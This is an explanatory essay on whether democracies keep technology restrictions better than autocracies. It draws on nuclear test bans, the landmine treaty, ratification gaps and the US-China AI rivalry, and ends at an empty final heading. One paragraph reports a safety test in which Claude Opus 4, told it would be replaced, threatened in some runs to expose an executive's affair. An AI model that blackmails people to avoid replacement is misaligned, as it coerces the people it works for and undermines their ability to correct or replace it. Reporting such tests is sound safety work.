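# Whether democracies are more reliable partners in restricting dangerous technologies

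## What the claim says and who makes it

Governments limit dangerous technologies through domestic laws and international agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits most of the world's states not to acquire nuclear weapons. A government sees little value in such an agreement if it expects others to refuse to join, cheat or withdraw, so it has to judge its partners in advance. Many people judge partners by their political systems and hold that democracies make better ones than dictatorships.

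The strongest form of the argument begins with the fact that citizens suffer when a dangerous technology goes wrong. Leaders whom citizens can monitor and vote out therefore have a reason to restrict the technology early, to honour the restriction while it binds them, and to leave it in place afterwards. A ruler whom nobody can remove lacks that reason. The claim is about tendencies, so a single counterexample, such as a democracy that breaks a treaty or a dictatorship that complies with one, would not refute it.

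### Three meanings of "reliable"

A reliable government may be one that is willing to adopt a restriction, one that complies while bound by it, or one that is likely to stay bound. A government can meet one of these standards and fail another. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and never left it, but ran a large secret germ-weapons programme the whole time. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, and lived under it for three decades. It then left the treaty in 2002 without violating it, after giving the required six months' notice. Inspections help against cheating but do not prevent this kind of open withdrawal.

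The distinction matters because people often treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another. A government that signs only agreements to do what it already intended will always comply, but because of this selection effect, its partners can't tell from its record whether it would accept a limit that went against its interests.

### What makes a state democratic, and how researchers measure it

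A state's regime type is its kind of political system, ranging from full democracy through one-party rule to rule by one person. Two features vary along that range. Democratic accountability is citizens' ability to learn what leaders do and to remove them for it through free elections. Executive constraint is the ability of courts, legislatures, parties or other elites to limit a leader's freedom to act alone, and it does not require voters. Parowczenko, in a thesis on military alliances, points out that both democracies and autocracies vary in their number of veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a policy change. The more veto players there are, the harder it is to change existing policy. If that is right, constraints should make states slower both to adopt restrictions and to abandon them.

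China shows how much one of the two features can change without the other. It has held no free national elections since the Communist Party took power in 1949. Mao Zedong alone could throw the whole country into the Cultural Revolution. After his death, the Party's leaders made rules to prevent a repeat. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms, and the top posts passed from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao to Xi Jinping about ten years apart. In 2018 the legislature removed the term limit, and Xi has since begun a third term. Chinese voters could not dismiss their leader in 1966 or 2005 and cannot today, but the leader's colleagues could restrain him far more in 2005 than at either of the other times. Scholars call a regime personalist when one leader controls appointments, security forces and policy without effective checks. Mao's late rule is a standard example, and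 how close Xi has come to it is disputed.

Most statistical work on the question uses one of two datasets. The Center for Systemic Peace's Polity dataset gives each country a democracy score and an autocracy score for every year, each from 0 to 10. Subtracting the autocracy score from the democracy score gives a result between −10 and +10, and researchers commonly treat +6 and above as democratic. Constraints on the executive supply up to four of the ten points in the democracy score; the rest come from how leaders gain office and how openly people compete for political influence. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country many specific questions and combines their answers with a statistical model that adjusts for how strictly each expert rates. Its electoral democracy index, from 0 to 1, covers clean elections, the right to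 vote, elected officials, and freedom of association and expression. A separate liberal democracy index adds the rule of law and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

The choice of measure affects what a finding means. If states with high Polity scores break fewer treaties, the reason might be voters, or it might be courts and legislatures that constrain the leader, and the combined score doesn't separate these explanations. If constraints on the leader are the reason, a party dictatorship with strong internal checks could be a decent partner and an elected strongman could be a poor one.

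### Where the general claim comes from

For most of the history of this argument, democracies were thought to be the less reliable partners, because changeable public opinion would make it hard for their leaders to sustain a commitment. Thucydides tells how the Four Hundred, the oligarchs who overthrew Athenian democracy in 411 BC, proposed peace to the Spartan king Agis and suggested that he would find them better to deal with than the fickle populace they had replaced. The political scientist Kurt Taylor Gaubatz quoted this passage at the head of *Democratic states and commitment in international relations* (1996), an article that did much to reverse the presumption. He argued that the values and institutions of liberal democracies should help them keep commitments, and found that military alliances between democracies had lasted longer than those between non-democracies or those that mixed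 the two.

Two books extended the idea. Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) is about legislatures. According to Alm and Burkhart's review, Martin disputes the realist assumption that international relations obey different laws from domestic politics, and ties cooperation between states to the demand for credibility. A legislature that helps make a commitment can make it more believable abroad, because the people who could later obstruct it have already had a say. In *Reliable Partners* (2003), Lipson sought to explain why democracies almost never fight one another, and credited constitutional democracies with a "contracting advantage", an ability to settle their conflicts with each other through lasting promises.

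None of this transfers easily to dangerous technologies. An alliance is a promise to help a friend, while a restriction is often a promise to a rival to give up something useful. How long alliances last is also evidence of whether states stay in agreements, but much weaker evidence of whether they cheat or are willing to sign. A larger problem is that Gaubatz's result and Lipson's argument both concern pairs of democracies, and Gaubatz found no such advantage for alliances between a democracy and a non-democracy. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be a mixed pair, the case where this literature gives the least reason to expect reliability.

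### The AI versions

Participants in the AI debate have adopted the intuition without drawing on much of the scholarship. The fullest recent statement is *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls on advanced chips and stops Chinese firms from copying American models through mass querying, which the paper calls "distillation attacks". By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules and norms for AI. In the other, the United States leaves these gaps open, Chinese laboratories nearly catch up, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

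The paper argues that the political system where the most advanced AI originates will shape how people develop and use it, that this responsibility belongs with elected governments, and that an authoritarian lead would make automated repression possible on a new scale. It also supports talks with China on safety, and says these go best when the United States has a large lead. It does not say, as readers may assume, that democracies keep agreements better than autocracies do. Its argument is that Beijing would come to terms because China was behind. That leverage comes from the lead itself, so a dictatorship with the same lead would have it too.

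One of the paper's arguments counts against the simple version of the claim. The paper warns that in a close race, companies on both sides will feel pressure to skip safety work, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. That reluctance would affect the American government as well as the Chinese one. On this reasoning, a democracy's willingness to restrict AI depends heavily on how far ahead it is, perhaps more than on its elections.

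Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had made a blunter case to a House of Representatives committee the year before. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so democracies will produce better technology for everyone, while AI from authoritarian countries will carry authoritarianism within it regardless of its builders' wishes. He also described an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 the role of assistant at a fictional company, along with emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, and concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". He could have meant that American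 authorities have no power over Chinese laboratories, which is true, but they have none over French laboratories either. Or he could have meant that Chinese institutions are unable or unwilling to control the risk themselves. The claim about democracies depends on the second reading. Clark supported it with tests of models from one Chinese company, DeepSeek, which are evidence of that company's practice in 2025 but only indirect evidence of a government's readiness to accept limits.

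Anthropic and other AI companies have money at stake in these arguments, so their support adds little to the evidence, though they may still be right. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic asks the US government to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips and models and to promote American AI abroad. In his testimony, Clark also asked for stronger export controls, and for faster federal purchasing of AI, including direct contracts between agencies and laboratories. He noted that all 18 American intelligence agencies already had Anthropic's government models. But he also asked for more government testing of AI models, which would cover Anthropic's own. Other firms have used the rivalry with China more crudely. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington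 Post* the day after Donald Trump's inauguration to tell him that America must win the "AI War".

People who want no restrictions at all also use the same low opinion of China as an argument. The investor David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI adviser, objected in 2026 to the idea of a federal agency that would test AI models. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that such an agency would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". So the belief that autocracies refuse limits can make a democracy less willing to adopt them.

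### The sceptics

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Tomás B. (2025) asked why everyone took it as an axiom that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be better in the American government's hands than in the Chinese Communist Party's. AGI means roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Tomás B. wrote as a citizen of neither country.

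Several replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* gave reasons that bear on restrictions. Erich Grunewald argued that censorship in China would hide accidents and reckless decisions, and that voters, courts, the press and non-profit groups give the United States more ways to correct a mistake. Another commenter answered that the leading laboratories are equally opaque because they publish little wherever they are. Jackson Wagner valued the fact that in America "a lot can change every four years". That is a strength for a citizen worried about bad leaders, but a concern for a foreign government deciding whether to sign a treaty with Washington.

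A more recent post, *China won't win the AI race* (2026), responds partly to Anthropic's framing and asks which government would sooner slow down. The author argues that China's ruling party is obsessed with holding power and so has every reason to fear a machine it cannot control. The author also believes the party seems to be planning to put officials in agencies and companies to watch for such a machine. The author admits to being no expert, and the evidence is thin. China turned down Nvidia chips that Washington had cleared for sale, and it publicised court rulings that protect workers whom AI might replace. Both suggest that Beijing puts some goals ahead of speed, but neither is a restriction on dangerous AI. Still, the post identifies a motive for restraint that has nothing to do with voters, and anyone defending the claim about democracies has to show that accountability is a stronger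 motive.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, thinks the race to build AGI is itself a mistake. *The Hopium Wars* criticises the "entente" strategy of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, deny its adversaries chips, and offer to share the benefits with countries that join. Tegmark argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that if either side builds AGI both lose, because it will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race", a phrase he also used in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), when a commission that advises Congress proposed a state programme to build AGI. If he is right about control, it hardly matters whether the winner is a democracy. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people who fear permanent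 dictatorship more than uncontrolled AI will accept a race that Tegmark would not.

Tegmark's alternative challenges the claim more directly. He notes that the United States, China and nearly every other country adopted safety standards for drugs and aircraft out of national self-interest. He expects the United States and China to regulate AI for the same reason, and thinks they could then align their rules. If he is right, regime type has little to do with a country's willingness to restrict a technology. But holding back on powerful AI might give a country's rivals a military advantage, which careful testing of medicines does not. Tegmark answers that an uncontrollable system gives nobody an advantage. That would persuade a government only if it shared his view of the danger and believed that the other government did too.

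### What would have to be true

For democracies to be the more reliable partners in all three senses, a chain of separate things has to hold:

1. Citizens learn that a technology endangers them, want limits on it, and get their government to act.
2. The government signs an agreement with other states, and its legislature makes the agreement binding.
3. A leader who breaks the agreement pays a political price at home, which scholars call an audience cost.
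4. The next government keeps the agreement, even if its own voters never liked it.
5. Journalists, legislators, courts or employees bring secret violations to light.
6. Authoritarian governments do worse on these points overall, and have no substitute of their own that works as well.
7. The advantage survives when the technology promises military power and the other party is a rival.

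## How public concern turns into restrictions

The first link in that chain has four steps. People have to notice a hazard, and enough of them have to care about it to vote or organise over it. Politicians have to believe that ignoring these people will hurt them politically. Finally, those who profit from the technology or rely on it must fail to block the restriction.

In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, an article on nuclear weapons and democracy, van Buuren distinguishes three ways for citizens to apply this pressure. They choose and remove officials, form organisations that lobby or protest, and sometimes decide directly, for instance in referendums. On technical subjects, organisations probably apply most of the pressure, since few people choose a president for his views on such subjects. But organisations gain influence through money, reputation and skill at argument, and van Buuren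 notes that they can therefore hinder public control as well as serve it.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small harms to many people rarely produce an organised demand. Suppose a rule would save 200 million people one dollar each per year and cost one manufacturer 50 million dollars. The total savings would be four times the cost, but the manufacturer would spend millions to stop the rule, and nobody would hire a lobbyist to save one dollar.

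Rivalry with another state makes a restriction even easier to block, because opponents can say it would help the enemy, and the facts that would settle the matter are often secret. Van Buuren adds that the greater the threat from outside, the more pressure a democracy faces to give up some democratic control to survive.

The argument also assumes that citizens are more cautious than their leaders, which may be false. Tobias Risse and Christoph Valentin Steinert ran four survey experiments on arms exports with citizens and members of parliament in Britain and Germany. Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* reports that both groups cared about human rights abuses and about the benefits to their own country, and that there was no evidence that one group weighed these concerns differently from the other.

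### Fallout becomes visible

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is probably the best-known case of public alarm about a military technology ending in an international agreement. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified American documents. The worst accident was in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb called Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 8 its testers expected. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them.

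The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health and attacked those who said it did. Its internal studies were less reassuring, particularly about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. Rain and snow carry strontium-90 to the ground, where plants take it up and cows eat the plants. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, children who drink the cows' milk build it into their bones and teeth.

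The health risk was the kind that Olson's theory predicts people will ignore. Burr and Montford cite a government study, completed in 2001, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Nobody can identify which deaths those were, and a family that lost someone to leukaemia in 1960 could not have known whether fallout was the cause.

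In December 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents of St. Louis, began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth to be measured for strontium-90. Its *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet* explained how strontium-90 travelled from the sky into children's bodies. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, churches, libraries and drugstores. According to Washington University in St. Louis, the survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and almost 300,000 by its end in 1970. Measuring teeth from families' own children made the hazard personal. Taking part also required almost no money or effort, which partly avoids Olson's problem.

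The baby tooth survey may well have helped to build the public support that the test ban treaty later needed, but it did not change President Kennedy's mind. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, he had supported a test ban since 1956, two years before the survey began. The St. Louis Beacon's *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (2008) gives the popular account, in which radioactivity in more than 300,000 teeth, together with a rise in childhood cancers, convinced him to sign. That number can't be right for 1963 if the collection reached that size only in 1970.

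### Whose opinion mattered

American voters had little to do with the first halt in nuclear testing. Adlai Stevenson's 1956 presidential platform included a test ban, and he lost. The winner, Dwight Eisenhower, was also interested in stopping the tests, and much of his reasoning concerned foreign opinion. In a 1954 meeting he complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned in 1958 that without some step towards arms control the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies. Much of the public opinion that influenced policy was therefore that of people who couldn't vote in American elections. An authoritarian government that wants allies can face that kind of pressure too.

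The Soviet Union increased the pressure for a test ban in March 1958 by announcing that it would stop nuclear testing unilaterally. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain also stopped. All three countries hurried to complete some last tests, and the moratorium began in November 1958.

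Negotiators then spent years on inspections, and organised opponents of a ban used the delay to argue against it. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a cheat could muffle an underground explosion. Air Force analysts concluded from American underground tests in 1958 that earthquakes and explosions were much harder to tell apart than the Geneva experts had thought, and that a treaty would therefore need many more inspections. Eisenhower's science advisers made the gist of this analysis public in January 1959. The analysis was wrong, because it greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The Soviets challenged the figures at the time, but the work was so highly classified that the Americans took several years to find the error. Voters and most members of Congress could not have checked it.

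The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, by resuming testing, and it exploded 31 devices in three months. This counts in favour of the claim about democracies, since the dictatorship broke the understanding first. But Kennedy had held back despite public opinion. The JFK Library cites a Gallup poll from July 1961, before the Soviet announcement, in which Americans favoured testing by two to one. Both leaders' armed forces were also pressing them to resume. Kennedy restarted underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April.

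### What the opponents kept

By 1963, Kennedy's main reason for wanting a test ban treaty was the spread of nuclear weapons. He said in March that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s, and he worried most about China. A history on the Nuclear Museum's website quotes two scholars who call the treaty "a direct response to growing public and scientific concern" about environmental damage. These accounts can both be true, since fallout made the public care about testing, while proliferation and the Cuban missile crisis made a treaty urgent for Kennedy and Khrushchev.

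Agreement became possible once negotiators dropped underground tests from the ban. Monitors could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty acceptable to Americans who could have blocked it. If the Joint Chiefs of Staff had testified against it, the Senate would almost certainly have rejected it. The Chiefs endorsed the treaty after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate voted 80 to 19 in favour. *Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control in Congress, describes such deals as a regular way of winning over experts whose endorsement reassures legislators.

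The compromise closely resembled a 1959 proposal by John McCone, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, to ban the tests that produced fallout and let the rest continue underground. Dulles had thought this politically impossible at the time. Burr and Montford judge the treaty a major success for public health, but they also conclude that it helped the superpowers develop their arsenals, because underground testing became routine. The public had objected to fallout contaminating milk, and once that largely stopped, most people had no personal reason to keep objecting to the weapons.

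Public approval came partly after the signing. The JFK Library describes Kennedy spending the next two months persuading "a fearful public and a divided Senate". Recent survey work suggests that this is common. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2025) ran surveys and an experiment in NATO countries for *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age*. According to Peace Research Center Prague, they argue that the subject is so complicated that people rely on simple rules of thumb, and that experts and politicians can easily sway public opinion. If so, a poll showing that citizens want a restriction may partly reflect what their leaders have told them.

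### Who signed and who refused

Two democracies, the United States and Britain, and a dictatorship, the Soviet Union, made the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Democratic France and authoritarian China refused to join, and both called it superpower hypocrisy. The state of each country's weapons programme explains this pattern, and regime type does not. The three founders had already run large numbers of atmospheric tests, whereas France had exploded its first bomb only in 1960 and China did not explode one until 1964. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and 22 Chinese atmospheric tests after the first, ending in 1980.

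The French case exposes a limit on accountability unrelated to industry or secrecy. France tested nuclear weapons thousands of miles from Paris. The fallout landed on Polynesians, who were too few to swing a French election, and worried Australians and New Zealanders, who couldn't vote in one. Van Buuren argues more generally that no single country can govern nuclear weapons democratically, since most of the people a nuclear war would harm are not its citizens. Voters can be expected to restrain a technology mainly when they bear the risk themselves.

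### The landmine campaign

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 shows that voters sometimes act on behalf of strangers. Anti-personnel mines were killing and maiming people in Cambodia, Angola, Afghanistan and other poor countries, often years after the fighting had ended. Six charities and human rights groups from Europe and the United States formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They had advantages that campaigners against most technologies lack. People could understand the injuries without statistics. Mines sold for a few dollars each, so manufacturers had little money at stake. Some respected soldiers also supported the campaign. Retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly urged President Clinton to accept a ban.

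The remaining obstacle was that governments had been discussing mines in a United Nations forum that required consensus for every decision, so any one of them could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing states to negotiate a treaty outside that forum and sign it by the end of the following year. Representatives of 122 governments signed it in December 1997.

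The United States did not sign the treaty banning landmines, although Clinton had called in 1994 for the eventual elimination of these weapons. He wanted an exception for the minefields that help to defend South Korea, and the other negotiators refused. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and both Koreas also stayed out. Israel said it needed mines to protect its borders against terrorist groups, as Risse notes in his 2022 dissertation on support for arms control. Finland, a stable democracy with a long Russian border, joined only in 2012 and has since decided to leave, as have several of its neighbours. Turkmenistan, Belarus and Sudan, none of them a democracy, became members. Both democracies and dictatorships refused to join, and many of them had a hostile frontier to defend.

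*Antinomies of Democratic Arms Control in the 1990s* describes a Peace Research Institute Frankfurt project on how far democracy itself drove such choices. The project compared ten Western democracies on landmines, nuclear and biological weapons and several other subjects. The ten differed widely. Ministries made most of the policy, and campaign groups had only selective influence, in a few countries. The researchers concluded that democracy was a background factor without direct effects. They also found that officials anticipated what the public would want when they drew up policy, so pressure may work without visible protest. But the best explanation for most countries and weapons was a state's image of itself. Canada, Ireland and Sweden, the most active of the ten, had come over time to see arms control as part of their identity.

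### What votes at the United Nations show

All ten of those countries were democracies, so the project could not compare democracies with other states. Tobias Risse's *Democracy and State Support for Arms Control* (2025) makes that comparison worldwide. Peace Research Center Prague, which calls it the first global quantitative study of the subject, reports the main results. Risse used UN General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016 and coded 1,178 resolutions by hand. He found a robust positive link between liberal democracy and support for conventional arms control, which covers weapons such as rifles, tanks and landmines. He found no overall link for nuclear arms control, but democracies were more favourable to nuclear resolutions sponsored by other democracies and less favourable to those sponsored by non-democracies.

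Risse attributes the nuclear result to "selective trust". Such trust may be prudent, but it would mean that a good proposal from Beijing or Moscow starts at a disadvantage with democratic governments. A non-democracy would have some reason to think that democracies welcome nuclear limits when other democracies propose them.

In the dissertation where Risse developed the scoring, a yes vote on a resolution that strengthens arms control scores 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no vote 0. He reverses the scores for resolutions that weaken it. Two intermediate categories cover resolutions with contentious passages or mixed effects, and he leaves out resolutions mainly about other subjects. Nearly 92 per cent of all votes favoured arms control. Average support was 0.984 on conventional weapons and 0.907 on nuclear ones, so the link between democracy and conventional arms control comes from differences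 within a very narrow range.

In the dissertation's earlier regressions, which combine all types of weapon, moving from the bottom to the top of V-Dem's electoral democracy index raises a state's score by about 0.01. That is equivalent to moving one step, from no to abstention or from abstention to yes, on two resolutions in every hundred. Possessing nuclear weapons lowers the score by 0.057, or about eleven steps per hundred resolutions. NATO membership lowers it by 0.012, slightly more than the full effect of democracy. Japan had the highest average score of any country, and the United States had by far the lowest.

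General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so these votes measure what governments say they support. Risse regards this as a strength, because governments can express their real preferences when a vote has no consequences. But they can also vote for measures they would never accept if binding. He notes that China has repeatedly joined states without nuclear weapons in calling for disarmament, though it has kept its own arsenal throughout. The data cannot show whether democracies would sign a binding limit or whether any state complied with one.

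*Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (Risse, 2025) uses the same voting record and finds that weaker states with a major power as a rival were less supportive of arms control, but major powers with major-power rivals were not. Risse argues that a strong state can bend negotiations in its own favour, so its weaker rivals expect most of the restrictions to fall on them, while two strong states can each hope to restrain the other. This is moderately encouraging for agreements between great powers, though the evidence again comes from votes that required states to give up nothing.

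### When voters want the weapon

Responsive government produces restrictions only if the public wants them, and sometimes the public wants the opposite. In 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party campaigned on a manifesto that included an Indian nuclear arsenal. It took office in March and tested nuclear weapons in May. People celebrated in the streets, and large majorities of city residents approved in polls. Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, then had to decide whether to test in response. Clinton telephoned him repeatedly and offered aid if he held back, but crowds demanded a test, and the opposition leader, Benazir Bhutto, taunted him for hesitating. Pakistan tested that same month and still celebrates the anniversary. A ruler who did not need popular support might have found it easier to accept Clinton's offer.

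French opinion has been more divided. The Communist and Socialist parties opposed the national nuclear force at first but accepted it in the late 1970s, which left voters with no large party that rejected it. When President Chirac resumed underground tests in 1995, most French people told pollsters that they disapproved. He carried out six and then stopped for good. Many French voters evidently wanted the weapon but not the tests, much as Americans in 1963 accepted the bomb but objected to the fallout from testing it.

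Even where voters approve of a nuclear arsenal, they have little control over what their government does with it. Van Buuren points out that legislatures consent to nuclear weapons by passing defence budgets, while a president or prime minister decides alone, or nearly alone, whether to use them. Secrecy makes it hard for citizens to judge the policy afterwards.

### Why a ruler without voters may agree to limits

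Khrushchev did not have to worry about an election when he signed the test ban. Burr and Montford's documents show several of his reasons for signing. A ban might keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and it would isolate China, with which he was quarrelling. A treaty without inspectors also helped hide Soviet weakness. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspections would have revealed "that we were in a relatively weak position". These are all reasons of state, and democratic leaders have similar ones. Kennedy, for example, had a similar worry about proliferation.

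Some governments also support restrictions to keep control of their own territory. Risse (2025), in *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control*, found that states fighting civil wars support limits on conventional weapons more than other states do, and argues that governments design these limits to fall mainly on rebels. In his dissertation, he adds that any government, elected or not, loses legitimacy when it fails to protect its people. Rebels in Sudan offered to give up landmines if the government committed to the treaty banning them. The government then backed the ban and asked for help clearing its minefields. By 2022, 54 armed groups worldwide had signed pledges modelled on such arms agreements. Most of those that had renounced mines were keeping their word, although none of the groups answered to an electorate.

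An autocracy lacks a way for outsiders to press for restrictions that the ruler doesn't want. In July 1961 Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had done most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed Khrushchev a note objecting to the resumption of tests. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the assembled officials and scientists, and the tests went ahead. American scientists who opposed testing could take their case to newspapers and Congress, and did, but Sakharov had no such option. In that same month, however, most of the American public would have disagreed with those scientists.

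## What governments sign and ratify

A government usually accepts a binding limit on a technology in two steps. A minister or diplomat signs the treaty, and months or years later the state ratifies it by formally declaring its consent to the other parties. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz note that scholars have studied signature much less than ratification, and ask how a country's diplomatic presence at the negotiations affects its decision to sign. Ratification involves people who took no part in the talks, especially legislators, and they may want something different.

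A state that has signed a treaty but has not ratified it does not yet have to carry out its terms, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states, or certain named states, have ratified them, so one legislature can hold up a restriction for everyone.

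Democracies differ in how easily their legislatures can block a treaty. In Britain the government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, so Parliament rarely stops a treaty that ministers have signed. To ratify a treaty, the American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 attend, 34 can block it, and because every state has two senators, those 34 can come from the 17 least populous states. This rule strongly constrains the executive, but it can easily work against what most voters want.

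### The Senate and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids the underground explosions that the 1963 treaty had allowed. The United States signed it on the day it opened for signature, 24 September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*. Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted in favour, leaving the treaty 19 votes short of approval, as Physics Today's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* reported. USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reports that leading members of both parties had tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, but that their attempt collapsed earlier that day. The Senate had not voted down a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles nearly 80 years earlier, according to the Arms Control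 Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

Lack of public support was probably not the reason. Vice President Al Gore claimed in a statement, reproduced in International Information Programs' *Text*, that the treaty had "the overwhelming support of the American people" and the endorsement of four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Gore was taking a side, but if he was even roughly right, neither popularity nor military backing was enough. In 1963 the endorsement of the serving Chiefs had been central to winning over the Senate. One difference was the Senate's relationship with the president, whom it had tried and acquitted after his impeachment eight months earlier. According to *Impeachment Drama Act III*, a Los Angeles Times commentary on the vote, distrust of the Clinton White House did as much to defeat the treaty as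 its technical shortcomings did. Foreign governments could not have anticipated that distrust when they signed in 1996.

When the Senate rejected the treaty, the United States had not carried out a nuclear test since 1992. Clinton promised to continue the moratorium, and International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) found a consensus among the treaty's Republican opponents that the country should keep to it. Its partners therefore got most of the treaty's immediate benefit, but a later president could resume testing without breaking or leaving any treaty in force.

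The refusal also affected other countries, because the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it. At the time of the vote, 154 states had signed and 52 had ratified, according to *Senate Defeat of Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), a statement by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group. The treaty has still not taken effect. China signed in 1996 but has never ratified, although its legislature could not have stopped the Party's leaders from doing so. It may have been waiting for the United States, in which case the Senate's vote gave it a convenient excuse. Israel, Egypt and Iran have also signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. Both the states that signed without ratifying and those that never signed include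 democracies and dictatorships.

### The ratification gap

The test-ban treaty is one case of a wider pattern. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines the ratification gap, the states that have signed an arms control agreement but not made it binding. The paper came out of a two-day event in April 2026, where arms control professionals, students and young researchers worked with a database of 128 agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. A few agreements account for much of the gap. In the database, 28 percent of signatories had not ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, against 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales. The database is somewhat out of date. It lists 33 states that have signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it,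 while the United Nations figures quoted in the paper give 25.

The team tested whether an agreement's design explains the size of its gap. They counted each agreement's verification mechanisms as a rough measure of how intrusive the checks were, noted whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and separated bilateral from multilateral agreements. None of these features had a statistically significant relation to the gap. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

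Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that treaty design matters little and that domestic politics probably explains the gap. The first inference is too strong, because a sample of 128 can easily miss a real effect when most agreements have little or no gap. Negotiators also design treaties with ratification in mind, as they did when they left underground tests out of the 1963 ban. A database would record such a treaty's modest terms and easy ratification, but not that stricter terms might have failed.

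The domestic politics explanation is based on earlier scholarship and individual cases, and the team did not use the database to test it. The main case is the United States, which the team describes as having the highest bar to ratification of any democracy. American presidents sometimes avoid ratification altogether. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has a gap of 100 percent in the database because its negotiators made it a political agreement that did not need Senate approval. In China, delays seem to come from strategic calculation and from bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. The team adds that the longer a signed treaty waits, the more likely a change of government is to remove the conditions that made signing possible. That risk is presumably greater where governments change often.

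The gap between signatures and ratifications also leaves out states that refuse to sign. For the test-ban treaty, it includes the United States, which signed but has not ratified, but not India, which never signed. A government that signs everything and ratifies slowly will look worse by this measure than one that refuses to sign. On average, democracies have ratified more arms control treaties than autocracies, though part of the difference may arise because both democracies and treaties became more numerous after the Cold War. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, a study of how quickly states ratified three treaties on such weapons, argues that democracies tend to ratify but that an insecure environment impedes or delays ratification. The refusals to join the landmine treaty fit the claim about insecurity.

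### Careful promises

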